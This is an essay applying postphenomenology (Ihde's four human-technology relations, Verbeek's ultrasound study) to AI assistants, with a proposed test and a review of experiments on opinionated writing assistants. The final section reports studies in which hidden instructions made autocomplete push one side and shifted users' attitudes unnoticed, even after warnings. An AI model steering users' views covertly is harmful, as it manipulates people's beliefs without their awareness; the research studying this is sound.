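# How Conversational AI Shapes What People Perceive, Judge and Intend: An Analysis by Human-Technology Relation

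## What does it mean for a technology to mediate experience?

Technological mediation is the way a technology in use helps shape how the world appears to a person and how the person acts in it. The idea belongs to postphenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology that the American Don Ihde (1934–2024) founded and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek later extended to ethics. Its members study particular devices, such as eyeglasses, thermometers and ultrasound scanners, rather than technology in general. They classify the uses of a device by the relation between the person, the device and the world.

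AI assistants are products built on large language models, and people use them by writing or speaking in ordinary language. A person may write through an assistant, learn about the world from its answers, confide in it, or depend on it without noticing. Any of these uses could change what the person perceives, judges right and intends to do. Whether they do is largely a question for researchers to answer with experiments, interviews and conversation records. Mediation theory provides the distinctions they need to ask it.

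### Intentionality, and what people and devices do to each other

Postphenomenology takes its central concept, intentionality, from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. Intentionality is the directedness of experience toward something, so it is broader than "intention" in the everyday sense of a plan. *Cyborg intentionality* (Verbeek, 2008) explains that people cannot simply see or think, but always see or think something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology* illustrates this with hearing. A tape recorder registers sound waves, whereas a person hears a cry for help, a car braking or a piece of music, and can hear music as music only because of a prior sense of what music is.

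Ihde (2003), in *Postphenomenology*, contrasts this view with an older picture of the mind as a camera obscura, a dark box in which an observer sees only images of the things outside and needs some guarantee that the images match them. Ihde instead treats experience as a relation between a living body and its surroundings, and devices can become part of that relation.

A technology may let a person experience things that no one can perceive without it. Radio telescopes pick up radiation that is invisible to the eye and translate it into an image that astronomers can see. Verbeek (2008) points out in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* that there is no earlier, natural sight of the star for this image to copy.

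Verbeek goes further and holds that person and world constitute each other when a technology is used. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course text from the University of Twente, puts the claim in its strongest form, that people and the world they experience are products of mediation and neither exists in a fixed form beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the modest example that someone who carries a mobile phone becomes, for everyone else, a person who can be reached.

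Taken literally, the strong form is hard to test, because a before-and-after comparison needs a person who already held some view before picking up the device. A weaker reading is enough for most purposes. On this reading, people come to a device with habits and convictions, and using it changes some of these along with what they notice. The phone example fits this well. The owner existed before the phone, but other people did not yet expect a quick reply, and perhaps the owner did not yet feel a duty to give one.

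### Neither neutral tools nor determinism

The most common view of technology, which philosophers call instrumentalism, is that technologies are tools. People use a device to reach their goals, and the device is good or bad only because of how they use it. Technological determinism is the contrary view that a technology more or less causes certain ways of living. A determinist might argue, for example, that the internet's open and non-hierarchical architecture will make the societies that use it more open and less hierarchical.

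The two views overlap. People who think of the mobile phone as a tool often ask about "the impact of the mobile phone", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this question already assumes a phone works in much the same way wherever people use it. Sociologists of technology reject that assumption. They have shown that designs result from social choices that could have gone differently, and that users keep finding uses for devices that designers did not foresee. Phenomenologists accept these findings but think they still leave technology and society as separate things that affect each other from outside.

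Ihde (1979) argues in *Technology and the transformation of experience* that any use of technology is non-neutral, meaning that it transforms experience in ways that one can describe. The term does not imply that a given transformation is good or bad. *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2021), which applies the theory to machine learning, likewise places it between determinism and the belief that tools are neutral.

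Critics at first condemned anesthesia severely on moral and theological grounds, but today it would be highly immoral to operate without it. Verbeek, who takes the example from the philosopher Gerard de Vries, reads it as a case of morality developing in interaction with technology. An instrumentalist could reply that people always wanted to avoid pain and that anesthesia merely served this wish. It did serve the wish, but it also changed what surgeons owe their patients, because surgeons could have no duty to operate painlessly until they were able to.

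### Ihde's four relations

In *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world, and gave each a short formula. An arrow stands for intentionality, parentheses enclose what belongs together in experience, and a dash marks a connection that Ihde did not specify further. In the formula for background relations, a slash marks the technology as being in the background.

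**Embodiment: (I-technology) → world.** A person wearing glasses and the glasses themselves form a unit directed at the world. The wearer looks through the glasses at the street and hardly notices them. Postphenomenologists call this "transparency in use", an idea they take from Martin Heidegger's analysis of tools. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and thinks of the hammer only when it breaks. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, adds that a tool still shapes how people deal with the world when they aren't thinking about the tool. Transparency is a matter of degree, since the wearer may still feel the frame pinch.

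Ihde defines embodiment as perceiving through a device, but Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, points out that some of Ihde's examples have little to do with perception. A driver, for instance, knows without measuring whether the car will fit through a gap but does not feel the walls through the bodywork. Brey returns to Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French phenomenologist from whom Ihde took several of the examples, and distinguishes embodiment in perception from embodiment in action. Merleau-Ponty's typist is an example of embodiment in action. A practiced typist no longer looks for the keys, which are an obstacle to a beginner at every letter. The same machine can therefore be transparent to one person and opaque to another, depending on practice. Brey's distinction matters for writing tools, which would fit the embodiment relation badly if it covered only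 perception.

In a **hermeneutic relation**, written I → (technology-world), a person learns about the world by reading and interpreting a device. The name comes from the Greek word for interpretation. For example, someone can read on a window thermometer that it is freezing outside without feeling the cold. The parentheses group the device with the world because the person is directed at the two together. Someone looking through dirty glasses can usually see that something is wrong, but a faulty thermometer shows a number that looks like any other, so the reader has to go outside or consult a different instrument to find the error.

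**Alterity relation: I → technology (-world).** A customer at a cash machine deals with the machine itself, answering its prompts and waiting for its response, and is less aware of the rest of the world. Ihde calls such a technology a quasi-other because people treat it somewhat like another being, although it is not a person.

Postphenomenologists disagree about whether the alterity relation involves mediation. Verbeek writes that devices mediate human intentionality in all of Ihde's relations except this one, because here the person's attention ends at the device. *Technological Environmentality* (Aydin, González Woge and Verbeek, 2018) counts all four relations as mediation. *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, suggests a sensible middle position in which a cash machine does not stand between the customer and anything else, but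 the way people come to understand such machines can affect how they perceive other things. If that is right, evidence about the alterity relation has to come from what people do after they turn away from the device.

**Background relation: I (-technology/world).** People eating dinner in a centrally heated house feel the warmth without noticing the boiler. Ihde called such a technology an "absent presence" and thought its effects might be subtler than those of a device in plain view. They are also harder to study, because people cannot easily report what they do not notice. Aydin and colleagues observe that their own school has given this relation much less attention than the others, even as more surroundings begin to sense and respond to the people in them.

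### Multistability, amplification and reduction

These relations are kinds of use, and a single device can pass from one to another. When a heating system breaks down, it stops being part of the background and becomes a machine that somebody has to deal with. Ihde calls the wider phenomenon multistability, meaning that one technology can have several stable uses and meanings. The standard illustration is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that viewers can see from above, from below or, with some effort, as a flat picture of an insect in a six-sided cell of its web. Each way of seeing the drawing is stable while it lasts, and nothing in the lines makes one of them the correct one.

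Inventors developed the telephone and the typewriter as aids for people who were hard of hearing or blind, but other users soon turned them into general equipment for talking and writing. The telephone later made people's relationships depend less on where they lived, and Verbeek stresses that it could do so only because people used it to communicate. An account of a technology's effects therefore has to specify how people use it, since different uses can have different effects.

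In any given use, a technology mediates experience by amplifying some aspects of the world and reducing others. An infrared camera pointed at a tree loses most of what the naked eye would see, but it shows whether the tree is healthy. Both effects come from the same design, so a description of what a device reveals is incomplete without what it hides.

Verbeek finds a parallel structure in action, where a device makes some acts easier and others harder. He draws on the sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who speak of "scripts" that designers build into objects. Drivers slow down at a speed bump to spare their shock absorbers, and people throw away a plastic coffee cup because it would not survive repeated washing. In another example, someone buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly and ends up regularly eating instant meals alone, an outcome neither the buyer nor the manufacturer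 chose. Verbeek also distinguishes the speed bump, which slows drivers physically, from a traffic sign, which slows them through its meaning. Most classic examples of scripts are material, like the speed bump.

### Verbeek's extensions

In *Cyborg intentionality*, Verbeek examines what the dashes in Ihde's formulas stand for and distinguishes three kinds of intentionality that involve both people and technology. One of these, *mediated intentionality*, covers the cases above, in which a person is directed at the world through a device.

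*Hybrid intentionality* arises when device and body fuse, as with a pacemaker or a microchip that improves damaged sight. Verbeek writes this as (I/technology) → world. Glasses can be removed, and we can still distinguish what the eye contributes to seeing from what the lens contributes. Verbeek argues that we cannot make this distinction with an implant, because a new experiencing being has formed. The category is broad enough that Verbeek also includes antidepressants.

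*Composite intentionality* is a revision of the hermeneutic relation. Verbeek replaces the dash between technology and world with an arrow: I → (technology → world). The technology has its own directedness toward the world, and the person is directed at the result. In an example from Ihde, a sound recorder captures background noise more loudly than a listener in the room would hear it, because only the listener attends to the sounds that matter at that moment. The Dutch artist Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours, so passing animals and ripples on the water vanish and only what lasts appears in the print. The artists' group De Realisten goes further by photographing identically shaped objects in different materials, such as wood and bronze, and combining the images so that a viewer sees one solid object, made of both materials, that does not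 exist. Verbeek calls this *constructive* intentionality because the apparatus produces a reality, whereas a thermometer represents one.

By "technological intentionality", Verbeek means the specific way in which a technology is directed at specific aspects of reality, which doesn't require the technology to have a mind. A thermometer, for example, registers only temperature. "Selectivity" would work nearly as well, and readers who dislike the word "intentionality" here can substitute it without losing the analysis. Verbeek's formula adds to Ihde's by making explicit that people who read an instrument take over its selection, usually without having chosen it.

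Other additions deal with newer devices. FutureLearn's *Verbeek’s theory of technological mediation* lists immersion, for environments that react to the people inside them, and augmentation, for equipment such as smart glasses that overlays information on what the wearer sees.

### The case of obstetric ultrasound

Verbeek's best-known claim is that artifacts take part in moral decisions, and the main evidence for it is a study of ultrasound in pregnancy. Dutch clinics at the time offered every pregnant woman two scans. The first, at 10 to 12 weeks, established the age of the fetus and, from the thickness of the nape of its neck, the risk of Down's syndrome. The second looked for a range of defects. It was scheduled at 20 weeks because abortion in the Netherlands was legal, under specific conditions, until the 24th week.

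An ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound into a picture that the people in the room read, so the relation is hermeneutic. Verbeek describes what this translation adds and removes. At 11 weeks a fetus measures about 8.5 centimeters and weighs 30 grams, but on the screen it seems as large as a newborn. The picture leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus appears to float free as a separate being. The picture can also reveal the sex, after which parents may start to use a name. All this makes the fetus appear as a person. It also appears as a patient, because the same equipment measures it and converts the measurements into risks of disease.

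The scan also changes the parents' role. Once it can find a defect while abortion is still possible, a congenital disease becomes suffering that somebody could have prevented, and the parents must decide what to do. They cannot escape this by refusing the scan, because refusing is now also a choice, and others may call it irresponsible. Verbeek describes a couple who want the early scan only to learn the expected date of birth. They know that the practitioner may be able to see the neck fold, and they find themselves studying the practitioner's face.

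The decisions that follow can be tragic. An early scan gives only the probability that the fetus has Down's syndrome. To be certain, parents need amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus that, by Verbeek's figure, causes a miscarriage in about one in 250 cases. That risk is often higher than the risk of Down's syndrome that prompted the test. Parents who go ahead have accepted, perhaps without thinking of it this way, that certainty is worth the risk of losing a healthy child.

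Verbeek's evidence that ultrasound changes what parents do is slight. It consists of a 2006 report in the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. Verbeek also grants that ultrasound can encourage abortion by revealing a disease or discourage it by strengthening the parents' attachment. The analysis therefore predicts that parents will face a decision, but not what they will decide. American-style laws that require a woman to view a scan before an abortion depend on a stronger prediction. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* identifies their basic presumption, that seeing the fetus changes how a woman might act toward it, and argues that such laws press women to recognize the fetus as a being for whom they are responsible.

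It is also hard to say how much of the effect is due to the scanner. A clinic that offers the test to everybody, a law that permits abortion until a certain week and a social norm in favor of screening all help turn parents into decision-makers. Verbeek includes these factors in his description. In a later text quoted by Philosophical Disquisitions, he says that disease becomes preventable suffering only where abortion is available. If the same machine were used under another law, the parents' position would be different, much as multistability would lead one to expect.

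Verbeek concludes from this case that moral agency is spread over people and artifacts, and that moral intentions belong to the combination of the two. The philosopher Aaron Smith objected that there is always a human "prime mover", even when a complicated situation makes it hard to find. Smith seems to be right about responsibility, since nobody could hold a scanner to account. But even if Verbeek's conclusion is wrong, the ultrasound case supports the more limited but still important claim that a device can change people's options and the terms in which they understand them, and that people then reason quite freely from there.

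Verbeek does not regard this as a loss of freedom. He draws on Michel Foucault, who saw ethics as work that people do on themselves, and argues that freedom lies in the stance people take toward the things that shape them. Parents can use the scan only to date the pregnancy, learn the risk of disability so they can prepare but have no further tests, deliberately take every test, or decline them all. Each choice requires them to understand beforehand how the scan will shape them.

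According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Olya Kudina and Verbeek have described a moral version of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easy to control only while its effects are still unknown. In the moral version, by the time people know a technology's effects, it may have changed the values they use to judge them. The post doubts that technology changes values this radically. For example, many people now treat internet access almost as a basic right, but people valued communication long before the internet.

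### How developers make an AI assistant

An AI assistant begins as a system for predicting text. Developers collect an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and cut it into short pieces called tokens. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection, where xₜ is the token that actually came next. Each term is large when the network gave that token a low probability. To predict well across so much text, the network has to learn grammar, many facts, styles of argument and which opinions people tend to express together.

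At this stage the network only continues documents. Given the first lines of a letter of complaint, it is likely to write more of the letter. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations in which one party gives helpful replies, and then on human ratings. Raters see two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score r, typically so that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference r(A) − r(B). They then adjust the assistant so that its replies score higher, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

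Many developers also write principles on topics such as honesty, dangerous requests and contested political questions. A model can grade or rewrite replies using these principles, and developers use the results in further training. For mathematics and programming, developers can train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Ratings and principles are where somebody's values enter the product most deliberately, and they resemble the scripts that Akrich and Latour describe. But unlike a speed bump, which acts on drivers physically, an assistant affects users mainly through the meaning of its sentences.

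The chat interface is added last. The network still receives one long text and extends it. The surrounding software assembles that text from the user's messages, the earlier replies and the company's instructions, which users normally do not see. It then displays the network's continuation as an answer. The assistant's name, its use of the word "I" and the box for typing the next message are choices of training and design. A company can put the same network behind a spelling checker or a program that sorts mail, where nothing appears to answer the user.

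## Which relation does an AI assistant occupy?

Because one model can run behind such different products, we cannot tell which of Ihde's four relations someone is in just from knowing that they use an AI assistant. Philosophers who have tried to classify these assistants give answers ranging from all four relations to none.

### All four relations

In a 2023 book chapter, Mikael Laaksoharju, Thomas Lennerfors and two colleagues found a place for chatbots in each relation. Lennerfors and Laaksoharju give general readers an example of each in *How to live well with AI chatbots*. In the embodiment relation, a chatbot extends its user by writing routine messages and scheduling meetings. Social media buttons that send short ready-made replies are an early form of this. In the hermeneutic relation, the chatbot picks out what matters in an email or, in a future use they imagined, rates the truth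 of politicians' claims during a televised debate. In the alterity relation, the chatbot is a patient speaking partner. ChatGPT's replies repeatedly included statements that it was not a person, but these statements used the word "I", and the text appeared gradually, as if somebody were typing it.

Their example of the background relation is the least like Ihde's. People who know that chatbots exist may start to doubt whether a human wrote what they are reading, even if they have never used a chatbot. Ihde's boiler warms the people in the house, whereas this effect comes from knowing about a technology. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025), in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*, quote an example from the chapter that is closer to the boiler, in which speakers on a video call stop thinking about the software that translates what they say and clarifies their rambling.

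The classification is useful in practice mainly because each relation raises its own ethical question. If a chatbot extends its user, the question is how much it should do on its own initiative. If it is a source of information, its picture of the world may be biased, and readers may lack the time and energy to check. If it is a partner that is always at its user's service, it may isolate people or lead them to expect the same service from each other. Once chatbots are as common as electricity, people may stop noticing their influence.

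The chapter makes a good case that all four relations are possible, but several of its examples were predictions, and the examples do not show how common each relation is. Laaksoharju and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Bing AI which relation they had with their users, and both answers leaned toward the hermeneutic one. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to such a question reflects what people have written about technology, not observation of its users.

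### Why the chat window may favor alterity

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann agree that ChatGPT has several stable uses, but they argue that its interface inclines people toward the alterity relation. To argue this, they first have to fill a gap in Ihde's theory, which deals with technologies that people can see, touch or handle. Ihde did not count mathematics as a technology until somebody built it into an instrument or a computer. He thought a device's material form creates a "path of least resistance", which users often follow although nothing forces them to. But ChatGPT arrived on laptops and phones that people already owned, so the devices' material form could not explain why people were suddenly using them so differently.

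They solve this by treating user interfaces as *quasi-material*. Like a material device, an interface makes some uses easier than others and so encourages stable habits, but it consists of information, and users recognize it as such. For example, someone who wants a weather forecast can open a weather site or ask ChatGPT. The laptop is the same, but the forecast reaches the person in a very different way. Verbeek could ignore the distinction between device and interface in the ultrasound study because a scanner and its interface form a single object, whereas people switch between apps on a laptop.

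An *active user interface* uses a language model to act as the user's partner in conversation. Earlier programs based on GPT-2 and GPT-3, predecessors of the model behind ChatGPT, continued text that the user had begun, so people operated them as writing tools. ChatGPT's interface, introduced in 2022, hides this procedure and imitates a messaging app, so people ask it to translate a paragraph much as they would ask a colleague. The voice assistants Siri and Alexa had already answered people aloud, but they needed specific commands and failed too often to be good conversational partners.

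Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann attribute the ease of these conversations to habit. People had spent years messaging friends they could not see, and they brought the same greetings, polite questions and thanks to AI assistants. Users do not believe that somebody is behind the screen. This helps keep the conversation going, because a user who expects only a quasi-other can tolerate an occasional strange reply.

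Their name for this pattern of use, "machinic embodiment stability", is unfortunate because it suggests the embodiment relation. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), a later overview, lists their paper as being about "quasi-embodied relations". But people have embodied the skill of typing and chatting, which they use to deal with the assistant as an other.

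The contrast with the older programs is persuasive, since those programs also used networks that predict text. But OpenAI changed the training as well as the interface, so some of the difference may be due to the replies rather than the chat window. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann also present no data on users. Researchers could test their claim by randomly assigning people to use the same model in either a chat window or a text editor, then asking how they had thought of it.

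People can experience a machine as an other even without an active interface. Yaghoobian (2025), in *The Writer In-between*, describes the philosopher Jacques Derrida's unease about writing on a Macintosh. The computer did not converse, yet Derrida wrote of its "internal demon" and felt as if he were dealing with another being's soul or desire.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) also ties the relation to the interface, but puts the relations in a historical order. A practiced typist embodies the keyboard. Voice assistants then move people toward alterity, because people speak to something that answers. Eventually the assistant becomes "ambient" and enters a background relation, shaping people's work without appearing to them as a partner or a tool. Product design may well be heading this way, but the first step compares a relation to the keyboard with a relation to the assistant.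 Someone who types to ChatGPT has both at once, because they use the keyboard without noticing it while facing the assistant as a partner.

### Several relations in one session

*Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) treats such overlaps as normal. The paper is about software that a language model writes while the software is in use. In the main example, a user sketches a garden on a tablet, and the system interprets the shapes and adds icons for different plants and a slider that shows the garden from spring to fall. When the user draws a pond, the system adds ripples and a note suggesting a water filter. When the user sketches a human figure and writes "Show to Maria", the system offers to share the drawing.

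All four relations occur here. The user draws without noticing the stylus, reads the garden's future from the slider, and receives suggestions as if from a partner, while a simulation runs in the background. Rost points out that the single gesture of drawing the pond can involve all four at once.

Rost stretches Ihde's terms by including the user's pauses and deletions under background relations. Rost's reason is that the system treats them as signs of uncertainty. But a background relation is about how a technology affects people who are not attending to it, not what the technology detects about them.

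The garden is also an invented scene, so it shows how the relations could overlap rather than how often they do. Some evidence comes from real users. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who talked to a chatbot called Day for a month treated it sometimes as a tool and sometimes as a friend, and that no two followed the same path.

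### Proposals to change the list

Rost concludes from the garden example that Ihde's list needs a fifth relation, *co-disclosure* (human ↔ LLM ↔ computer). Unlike a thermometer, which exists before anyone reads it, the seasonal slider exists only because of what the user drew. It then influences what the user draws next, so the user and the model together determine what the computer is at that moment. This difference is real, but it concerns how the device comes into existence. Ihde's relations describe how a person is directed at the world once the device exists, and the user reads the slider in much the same way as any other instrument.

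*Vibe-Creation* (2026) rejects all four categories for creative work with generative AI. According to the paper, people often begin with only a vague impulse, and the model's responses help turn it into an intention. The paper calls this relation "transductive", meaning that each side becomes what it is only once the relation begins, and calls what emerges the "Third Entity".

Many people find out what they want to say from a draft. This probably does not require a new category, because people also form intentions in the relations that Ihde described. The parents in Verbeek's ultrasound study had no plans about a heart defect until a scan showed them one, and a conversation with a friend can turn a vague wish into a decision. The central claim of mediation theory is that technologies help to form intentions, and Ihde's list distinguishes some of the ways this happens.

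*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* proposes replacing Ihde's list altogether. It builds on the philosophers Albert Borgmann, who wrote about devices that deliver goods through hidden machinery, and Martin Buber, who distinguished relating to an "It" from relating to a "Thou". In this typology, instruments extend what a skilled person can do, devices deliver results without requiring skilled engagement, and companions simulate human presence or substitute for it. The typology draws attention to skill, which Ihde's formulas leave out. Someone who has an assistant write all their letters may look through it as easily as through a pair of glasses, but gets no practice in writing them. But the typology has no separate type for reading the world from a device's output, so it would be less useful for studying what people come to believe.

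The alterity relation is the hardest to apply. Mykhailov (2025), in *Editorial for the Topical Collection "Postphenomenology in the Age of AI"*, writes that the classical notion is "under pressure" because AI systems may be quasi-others in a more radical sense than earlier machines. In the same collection, Soraj Hongladarom and Auriane van der Vaeren even regard the model as an interpreter of texts in its own right. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) challenges the notion for the opposite reason, since people in intimate relationships with an AI experienced it partly as an other and partly as a reflection of themselves.

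Mykhailov and Nicola Liberati object, more basically, that the formulas have two poles, person and world, and none for the technology. In an embodiment relation the technology merges with the person, and in a background relation it disappears into the world. Verbeek's formula for composite intentionality does give the technology an arrow, but they reply that it still emphasizes the human intentionality to which Verbeek adds that arrow.

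Their main example is deep brain stimulation, in which an implant sends electrical pulses to part of the brain, for instance to reduce a tremor. Newer implants also record brain activity, respond when they detect an abnormal signal and send data to outside computers. The patient notices only that their hand is steady. An analysis that starts from the patient's experience could easily miss most of what the implant does.

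Mykhailov and Liberati make this argument about implants, but it also applies well to assistants. The company's hidden instructions affect every reply, so two people could be in the same relation to two assistants and come away with different beliefs because the instructions differed. Researchers therefore have to examine the product as well as the user's experience of it. The relations are still useful because they describe what the user takes the reply to be.

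### A test of four questions

None of these proposals includes a method for deciding which relation an interview or a conversation record shows. The test below is this report's own and consists of four questions derived from Ihde's definitions. Nobody has validated it yet.

**Where does the user's attention rest?** This question comes from the arrows in Ihde's formulas. In FutureLearn's example, people speak with each other through the phone, not to the phone itself.

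**Who seems to be the author of the result?** The parentheses suggest this question. When they enclose the person and the technology, the technology's contribution seems to be the person's own work, but when they enclose the technology and the world, its output seems to come from the facts. For example, someone who reads a thermometer takes the number to be the temperature outside, not a judgment made by the device.

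**What does a failure look like?** A broken tool draws attention to itself, as Ihde notes in *A phenomenology of instrumentation* (1979), but a faulty thermometer does not. Postphenomenologists have written little about failures. Mykhailov describes a paper by Luca Possati that criticizes them for this and argues that AI breakdowns can show people the technology's limits.

**What does the user check?** People tend to check where they think a mistake could occur, so their checks indicate what they take the output to be.

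| Relation | Attention rests on | The result seems to come from | A failure looks like | The user checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | the task, or the person addressed | the user | words or actions that do not fit what the user wants | whether the result matches the user's intention |
| Hermeneutic | the facts that the output describes | the facts | a false statement that looks like a true one | other sources |
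| Alterity | the assistant | the assistant | a misunderstanding or a disappointing reply | whether the assistant has understood and deserves trust |
| Background | something else | nobody in particular | a gap with no obvious cause, or nothing visible | nothing |

Attention and authorship are matters of experience, so researchers have to ask users about them. Failures and checks often appear in the conversation record, for example when a user rewrites a draft, asks for a source, or types "that's not what I meant".

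The test works least well for background relations, because asking people about something they haven't noticed draws their attention to it. A better approach in that case would be to switch the system off for some users and see what changes. When the four answers point to different relations, the user is probably in more than one.

### One job offer, four uses

Suppose that Ingrid, Tom, Farah and Walter have each received a job offer from another city, and that they all use the same assistant.

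Ingrid has decided to accept the job and asks for a draft of her reply. She is thinking about her future employer, and she will sign the letter as her own. She checks the draft for failures, such as sounding more eager than she feels or agreeing to a starting date she wanted to discuss. This is an embodiment relation, in the sense that covers action as well as perception. It would be less clear if the draft asked for moving costs and she hadn't thought of that, because she would know the idea was not hers even if she kept the request.

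Tom has not decided, and asks the assistant to compare the two cities. His relation to it is hermeneutic, because he reads its figures for rents, commuting times and schools as facts about the cities and hardly thinks about the assistant itself. An outdated rent would look like any other number, so he checks a few rents against current listings. But this will not show him what the comparison leaves out. If it does not mention how far each city is from his elderly father, he may give that distance less weight than he otherwise would.

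Farah spends an evening talking the choice over with the assistant. She waits for its replies and is annoyed when one of them ignores the fact that her partner cannot move before the summer. She doesn't look anything up, but she explains her situation again to make sure the assistant has understood it. All four answers point to alterity. We can't tell from them whether the conversation changed her view of the job, which depends on what she thinks and does afterward.

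Walter's mail program has placed a two-line summary he did not ask for above the employer's message, giving the salary and the deadline for a reply. He takes the summary to be what the employer wrote and does not check it. If it omits that the salary is negotiable, he may never find out. He is reading the offer, but the system that selected its contents is in the background. Lennerfors and Laaksoharju classify picking out the important points of an email as hermeneutic, and they would be right about a user who had asked for the summary and knew where it came from. The relation therefore depends on more than what the software does.

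A person can also move between relations quickly. Suppose Ingrid's draft praises the new city's public transport. She asks whether it is really that good, and is now using the assistant to learn about the world. A minute later she types "Am I making a mistake?" and is treating the assistant as a partner. The person and the product are the same, so the relation must belong to the moment of use. This fits the view in FutureLearn that technologies are only what they are in their use. Yaghoobian similarly argues that the essence of a writing technology lies in the relation between the writer and the tool.

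Products and users still matter a great deal because they make some moments much more likely than others. The chat window made it easier for Ingrid to ask her last question than a "Draft reply" button would have. Walter's mail program put him in a background relation without giving him a choice. A user who has sent hundreds of drafts may glance at the next one and send it, while a newcomer may read every sentence with suspicion.

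An effect can also last longer than the relation that produced it. If Farah's conversation convinces her that moving would be brave, she may read a comparison like Tom's differently the next morning. To find such effects, researchers would have to classify each exchange and then follow the person over time. A survey that measured only how often people use an AI assistant would put Ingrid, Tom and Farah in the same group, and it might miss Walter because he does not know he has used one.

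## What changes when people write through an assistant?

Ingrid, whose letter was an example of embodiment, had to ask for her draft. But many email programs and word processors now suggest the rest of a sentence in gray as the writer types, and the writer can press tab to accept it. If people look through such a tool as they look through glasses, they should have trouble noticing what it contributes. Researchers have tested this by giving people an assistant that favors one side of an issue, then measuring what they write and what they think afterward.

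### Biased suggestions and attitudes

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3, which continued their text when they paused for about a second and a half. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

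The assistant had a large effect on the essays. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. The effect on attitudes was smaller but still clear. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, versus 35% of the control group. That difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the opinions in the essays.

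Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner. Those who wrote quickly were more affected, but people who spent four to six minutes also wrote essays that leaned toward the assistant's side. A more serious weakness is the lack of a measure of people's opinions before the task. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask beforehand because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. They asked afterward what people had thought before the task, and the assistant had slightly shifted even these recollections.

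Several of the same researchers dealt with this weakness in a later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favor of the tests, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help.

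*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale. On this scale, 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes" (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*), so the shift would move an undecided person about a quarter of the way to "yes".

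About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its text, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Because these people chose to accept nothing, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably began with a lower opinion of the tests than average, which would make their measured shift smaller than the real one.

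The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that some of its influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. The comparison is important for mediation theory because people met the same arguments in different ways, and any audit of a model's effects on values would have to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of how people meet them. The study does not separate these perfectly. People read the list all at once before they began, whereas each suggestion continued a sentence they had just written, so timing and repetition may explain some of the difference.

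In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. Someone who typed "In my view" might see a continuation arguing that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who used the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions toward its position, while the control group did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports this shift on all the topics.

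Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others afterward. Neither measure reduced the shift, which surprised the researchers because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Most people had not noticed a bias on their own, and about three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each suggestion to work.

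A different kind of notice did change people's behavior. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with suggestions from GPT-4o. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions, mostly about society, trust, security and religion. On average, people who saw a chart took 20% less of their text from the assistant, but the difference was statistically clear only for those who saw it before answering the same questions themselves. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions changed anyone's attitudes. In the standardized testing experiment, attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no text, so taking less text may not do much to prevent such shifts.

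People sometimes keep their writing habits despite an assistant's suggestions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether bias passes from models into co-written text. It cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which stories kept their stereotypes even though the model suggested words that went against them. Those suggestions were single words, whereas the suggestions about standardized testing ran to about 24 words, long enough for a complete argument.

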